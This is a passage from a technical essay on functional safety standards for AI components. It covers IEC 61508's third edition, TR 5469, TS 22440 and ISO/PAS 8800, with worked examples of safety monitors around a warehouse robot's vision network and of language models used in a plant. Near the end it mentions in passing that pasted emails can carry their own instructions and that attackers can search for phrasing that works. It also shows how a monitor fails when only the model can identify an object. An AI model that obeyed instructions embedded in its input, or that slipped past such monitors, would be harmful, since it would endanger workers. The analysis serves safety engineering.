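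The report puts the network in class II on the grounds that developers can identify a set of available methods for each property. This reason is also weak, because it leaves open whether those methods make the network good enough. Ladkin raised the same question about the technique tables in 2010. *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* (Ladkin, 2024), a comment on TR 5469, still calls it an open question how to verify and validate machine-learning subsystems in safety-critical applications. Germany's occupational safety and standardisation commission, KAN, made a related point while the report was in draft. Its *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety* notes that a deep-learning system is too complex for anyone to describe in full, which makes a complete evaluation difficult.

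The report departs from IEC 61508 on numbers. Where proof is impossible, it has developers derive an acceptable failure rate for the model from the goals for the whole system, and calculate from that rate how much test data they need. The draft of the new software part still has the statement from IEC (2025) that the probability of systematic failures "cannot in general be quantified". Both positions can be right, because the model's mistakes are frequent enough to count and those in the library that runs it usually aren't.

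### The third edition and TS 22440

The third edition of IEC 61508 will refer to AI as a "software technology class". Part 4 will define the classes, and the requirements on AI will consist only of references to outside guidance. The draft scope in BSI's *BS EN IEC 61508-1 ED3* covers class I software unconditionally, and class II only with additional requirements from ISO/IEC TS 22440, the successor to TR 5469. It doesn't include class III, although the parallel clause in BSI's *BS EN IEC 61508-3 ED3* is unclear and could be read as including both.

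A note to the Part 1 clause allows SILs to apply to the hardware that runs software of any class, including class III. This is consistent because a chip wears out in the same way whatever it calculates. But a supplier could truthfully sell a computer with SIL 2 hardware for running a class III network, and a careless buyer could conclude that the network is also SIL 2. Redmill's complaint about the "SIL 3 pump" applies here.

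TS 22440 is a technical specification, so unlike TR 5469 it can contain requirements. It is still in draft. ISO/IEC closed the comment period on Part 3, which will contain application examples, on 11 April 2026. IEC registered the final draft of its own software part on 1 June. If the third edition comes out first, developers of class II elements will have to meet requirements in a document that isn't final.

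In aviation, EASA currently accepts no trained model above level C. The IEC scope clause sets no maximum SIL and instead considers whether suitable methods exist for the technology. TS 22440 may add a maximum. If it doesn't, the draft would in principle allow a class II network in a SIL 4 function, and acceptance would depend on how strictly assessors interpret "suitable methods".

### ISO/PAS 8800 for road vehicles

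In December 2024, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*. It adapts two existing automotive standards, ISO 26262 for faults and ISO 21448 for performance insufficiencies, to the parts of a vehicle that use AI. A PAS, or publicly available specification, is a document that ISO can publish before a full international standard is ready.

If a car's pedestrian detector missed someone because its chip had failed or a programmer had mixed up two memory addresses, engineers would use ISO 26262. If fog hid the pedestrian from a detector that was working as designed, they would start from ISO 21448. ISO/PAS 8800 covers the model in more detail. Engineers would use it to set measurable safety requirements for the detector, such as a maximum miss rate in fog at a given distance, check whether the training data had enough foggy scenes, and decide how to monitor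 for the problem in cars already on the road.

The specification centres on an assurance argument, in which developers explain why their evidence shows that the remaining risk is acceptable. It doesn't set an error rate that every model must meet, and the carmaker has to choose and defend the numbers it uses as evidence. The hardware targets in ISO 26262 still apply to the chips, and developers still need a disciplined process, especially for data. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous vehicles, also requires a safety case. It mostly lists what the case should cover and leaves developers to work out how to make it.

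This approach suits a technology that has no agreed thresholds. It shares a weakness with the Overarching Properties in aviation, which is that a poor argument can look much like a good one to an assessor with little time. Two carmakers could choose miss rates that differ by a factor of ten and both produce a well-organised case, and the form of the argument would not show which rate was acceptable.

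### Putting a simple monitor around the model

Designers can avoid much of this difficulty by not relying on the model for safety. The trained model does the main task, and a monitor, either a simple conventional program or a separate device, can overrule it. The SIL applies to the monitor, whose developers meet the usual requirements. The model moves from usage level A1 to level C, because it no longer performs the safety function but can still affect how often the monitor has to act.

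IET's *Assurance in a connected world*, a set of slides on the classification, treats assuring safety from outside the AI as the only option for class III. In *State of the art for responsible use of artificial intelligence* (2024), a report for Norway's petroleum safety regulator, DNV expects the industry to keep relying on barriers that control an accident when something else has failed.

TR 5469 describes several versions. A monitor can switch to a simple back-up controller, or just cut the power, when the model's behaviour looks unsafe. A "safety cage" instead lets the model choose freely within limits. Suppose a trained planner picks the speed of a warehouse robot. The robot needs t seconds to react and brakes at a metres per second squared, so at speed v it can stop within a distance d if

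v × t + v² ÷ (2a) ≤ d

With a reaction time of half a second and braking at 1 m/s², the robot needs 1 metre to stop from 1 m/s and 3 metres to stop from 2 m/s. The cage calculates the left-hand side for the speed the planner proposes and allows only speeds that satisfy the inequality. A cruder rule, such as stopping whenever an object comes within 1 metre, would act too late at 2 m/s, so the limit has to depend on the robot's state.

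The report's main warning is that limits can be too tight. If the cage allows only 0.5 m/s everywhere, the robot is safe, but the planner only copies the limiter, so the warehouse has no reason to pay for the planner.

A monitor works best when it checks a fact about the world that it can measure independently of the model. Monitors that assess the model itself are weaker. They can check whether an input resembles the training data, but simple range checks are unlikely to reveal gaps in data as complex as images. They can also use the model's own confidence, but classifiers often give wrong answers with high confidence, and a small disturbance to the image can cause such an error.

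### A camera and a laser scanner

A safety laser scanner sweeps a beam in a horizontal plane near the floor, times the reflections to measure distance, and triggers a stop when anything enters a set zone. It stops the robot for a person, a box or a dropped broom, so it doesn't need to recognise people.

Suppose somebody walks into a robot's path once an hour, and a camera network that detects people misses one in 1,000. If the robot relied on the camera alone, it would fail to stop about once in 1,000 hours. That rate, 10⁻³ per hour, is 1,000 times the maximum SIL 2 allows for a function in frequent use.

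Suppose the robot also has a scanner certified for SIL 2, with a dangerous failure rate of 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. The network slows the robot or steers it round people while they are still far away, and the scanner stops it if they get too close. The claim for the stopping function then consists of the figures for the scanner, safety controller and brakes, together with their systematic capability, and doesn't include the network. The operator can retrain the network every month without reopening that claim. If a new version misses one person in 100, the robot will make more emergency stops, but the claim will still hold.

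The designers shouldn't take credit for the camera too by multiplying its miss rate by the scanner's failure rate to get 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour. Both devices rely on the same brakes. The scanner's figure also covers only hardware failures, so it leaves out people whom the scanner can't detect even when it works perfectly, such as a worker leaning out from a shelf above the plane of the beam. If the worker's hunched posture also makes the camera miss them, both devices fail on the same person.

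### A mistake that the scanner can't expose

The robot also has to drive right up to pallets to pick them up. The scanner would stop it every time, so the designers mute the relevant part of the scanner's zone during a pick-up. TR 5469 lists muting among the safety functions of its example warehouse robot. Suppose the camera network switches on the mute signal when it detects a pallet.

Suppose a worker crouches in the bay and the network classifies them as a pallet. The scanner detects an object at the distance the network gave, and the speed is within the cage's limits. Every simple check passes, so the robot drives on. The scanner can confirm that an object is there, but the safety of this movement depends on what the object is, and only the network identifies it. The network has therefore in effect returned to usage level A1.

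Its error rate then matters again. Suppose the robot makes 50 pick-ups an hour, and at one in 100,000 of them a person is crouching where the pallet should be. This happens once in 2,000 hours, or 5 × 10⁻⁴ times per hour. If the network mistakes one in 100 of these people for a pallet, the robot drives into somebody 5 × 10⁻⁶ times per hour, five times the SIL 2 limit. To meet the limit, the network may make this mistake with at most one crouching person in 500, even if everything else works perfectly. By the rule for tests without failures, 1,500 representative cases without a mistake would support that rate at 95% confidence.

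This test is feasible, but making it representative is hard. The developers would need people of different sizes in different clothes, in the warehouse's actual lighting, partly hidden by the kinds of objects found there. The one-in-100,000 figure is also a guess about how people will behave around a machine that doesn't exist yet.

A second, separately trained network could check the first. TR 5469 suggests using different teams, training data, labelling rules and sensors, and describes independently trained models as unlikely to go wrong on the same test cases. After Knight and Leveson's experiment, this isn't safe to assume. TR 5469 also suggests using simulation to show that redundant networks don't fail together. If 10,000 simulated crouching people produce no shared mistake, the developers can claim at 95% confidence that both networks fail together on fewer than about three in 10,000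 such cases. That would be enough for this robot if the simulation were realistic, but far from enough for a function that meets such a case every few minutes.

Most designers would probably do better to change the task. They could fence off the pick-up bay, or have the robot cover the last metre so slowly that a contact-sensitive bumper can stop it without injury. Either change restores a simple check that doesn't depend on recognising anything.

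Cars have fewer safe fallbacks than warehouse robots. A warehouse robot is safe when it stands still, but a car that brakes hard on a motorway for every radar echo from a bridge or a metal plate would cause rear-end collisions. The system has to distinguish echoes that require braking from those that don't. This is one reason BMW's engineers estimated the performance of their sensors statistically instead of relying on a simple monitor for safety.

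### Grading the evidence for a trained model

If a model has to carry a safety function, its developers need to know how much evidence is enough for a given level of risk. In 2019, Henrik Putzer proposed a quantity called λ_AI, a counterpart for AI to the hazard rate that engineers use for hardware, but didn't define it precisely. An annex of TR 5469, which draws mostly on an earlier guideline, has a scheme closer to IEC 61508's technique tables. It grades practices by low, middle and high requirements, and each grade includes the practices below it:

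| Subject | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks | Record the main causes of reduced safety | Analyse risks and their effects across the whole system | Study past cases and use methods such as fault trees |
| Coverage of conditions | Some data for each major risk factor | Data for every pair of condition values | A stricter standard set for each risk, such as every triple |
| Variety of data | Check sources for bias | Estimate how often each case occurs and compare the data with it | Look for hidden correlations within each case |
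| Robustness | Standard training precautions, such as cross-validation | Train and test on deliberately disturbed inputs | Calculate how large a disturbance the model can tolerate, or prove it |

The coverage row is more informative than EASA's cells alone because it gives a method for when there are too many cells to fill. The earlier example design domain had five parameters with ten ranges each, or 100,000 combinations. It has 1,000 pairs of values from different parameters, and each image covers ten of them, so a little more than 100 well-chosen images could cover every pair. Covering every triple takes at least 1,000 images.

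These are minimum standards for variety and have almost nothing to do with error rates. One image of heavy rain with low sun satisfies the rule for that pair, even if the detector fails on nine out of ten such scenes. A set of images that covers every pair can still miss a mistake that occurs only when three conditions combine, such as rain, low sun and a dark coat.

The annex doesn't match its grades to SIL 1 to 4, and it contains no evidence on how much each step reduces dangerous errors. The technique tables for ordinary software have the same gap, but researchers could close it for the annex by training detectors to each grade and comparing their error rates on the same fresh images. Until then, a developer would be wiser to treat the grades as a checklist and base the safety claim on measured error rates for each condition of use.

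### Language models as components

A general-purpose language model, such as the one behind a chatbot, is harder to classify than a camera network. TR 5469 has no separate category for such models, so they have to be classified using its general definitions. Class I doesn't apply, because nobody can trace a model's answers to a specification. Class II would require developers to identify the properties needed for safety and the methods that achieve them. That may be possible for a narrow task, such as sorting maintenance notes into six categories, but it isn't possible at present for open-ended tasks, so class III is the natural reading for those.

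Suppose a plant lets operators type instructions such as "isolate line 4 for repair", and a language model chooses which valves to close. Many such models pick their words partly at random, so the same instruction can get different answers. This isn't the main problem. In Ladkin and Littlewood's formula, an input is either always right or always wrong. One can replace that with q(d), the probability of a wrong answer to instruction d:

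pfd = Σ f(d) × q(d)

The rule for tests without failures still works with this change.

The difficulty is f(d), the frequency of each instruction. A pressure trip receives a few kinds of demand that engineers can describe, but people can phrase an instruction in endless ways, make spelling mistakes, or paste in an email that contains its own instructions. Someone who wants to cause harm can look for phrasing that works, which was Jensen's objection for weapon systems. If the supplier also replaces the model every few months, the test record starts over each time.

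A conventional interlock can block some bad commands, such as closing the line to a relief valve. It can't detect that the model has isolated line 5 when a mechanic is about to open line 4, because isolating line 5 is a normal action. Protection against that mistake has to come from elsewhere, such as a rule that the mechanic locks the valve by hand and checks a pressure gauge on the pipe before opening it.

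At level C, a model might only summarise alarms for the control room. If it leaves out a slow rise in pressure, the operators respond late and the trip has to act more often, which affects the rupture rate in the same way as the heating model described earlier. The plant can limit this risk by showing the original alarms beside the summary and by designing the trip for the number of demands it would face if operators ignored the summary.

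The most common use is probably in development, at level B, where programmers have a language model write code for a safety function. The code is ordinary software, so the existing techniques apply to it, and the model counts as a tool. The draft third edition has a mandatory annex on confidence in such tools. This confidence can come from sources such as careful development of the tool and a history of successful use. A language model usually has little of either, so the developers have to rely on checking its output. The draft of Part 4 from IEC (2025) defines "direct verification" as a check on a tool's output that doesn't depend on any other software tool.

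A person who reviews the code against the requirements meets that definition, but a second language model doesn't, and it may share the first one's misreading of an ambiguous requirement. Voting among several models' versions isn't enough by itself, because a claim for a SIL 3 trip would need evidence of how often the versions fail together. A misreading can also carry over when one model writes both the program and its tests. If the model gets the units wrong in "close the valve when the pressure exceeds 12", the code will trip at the wrong pressure and the test will accept it.
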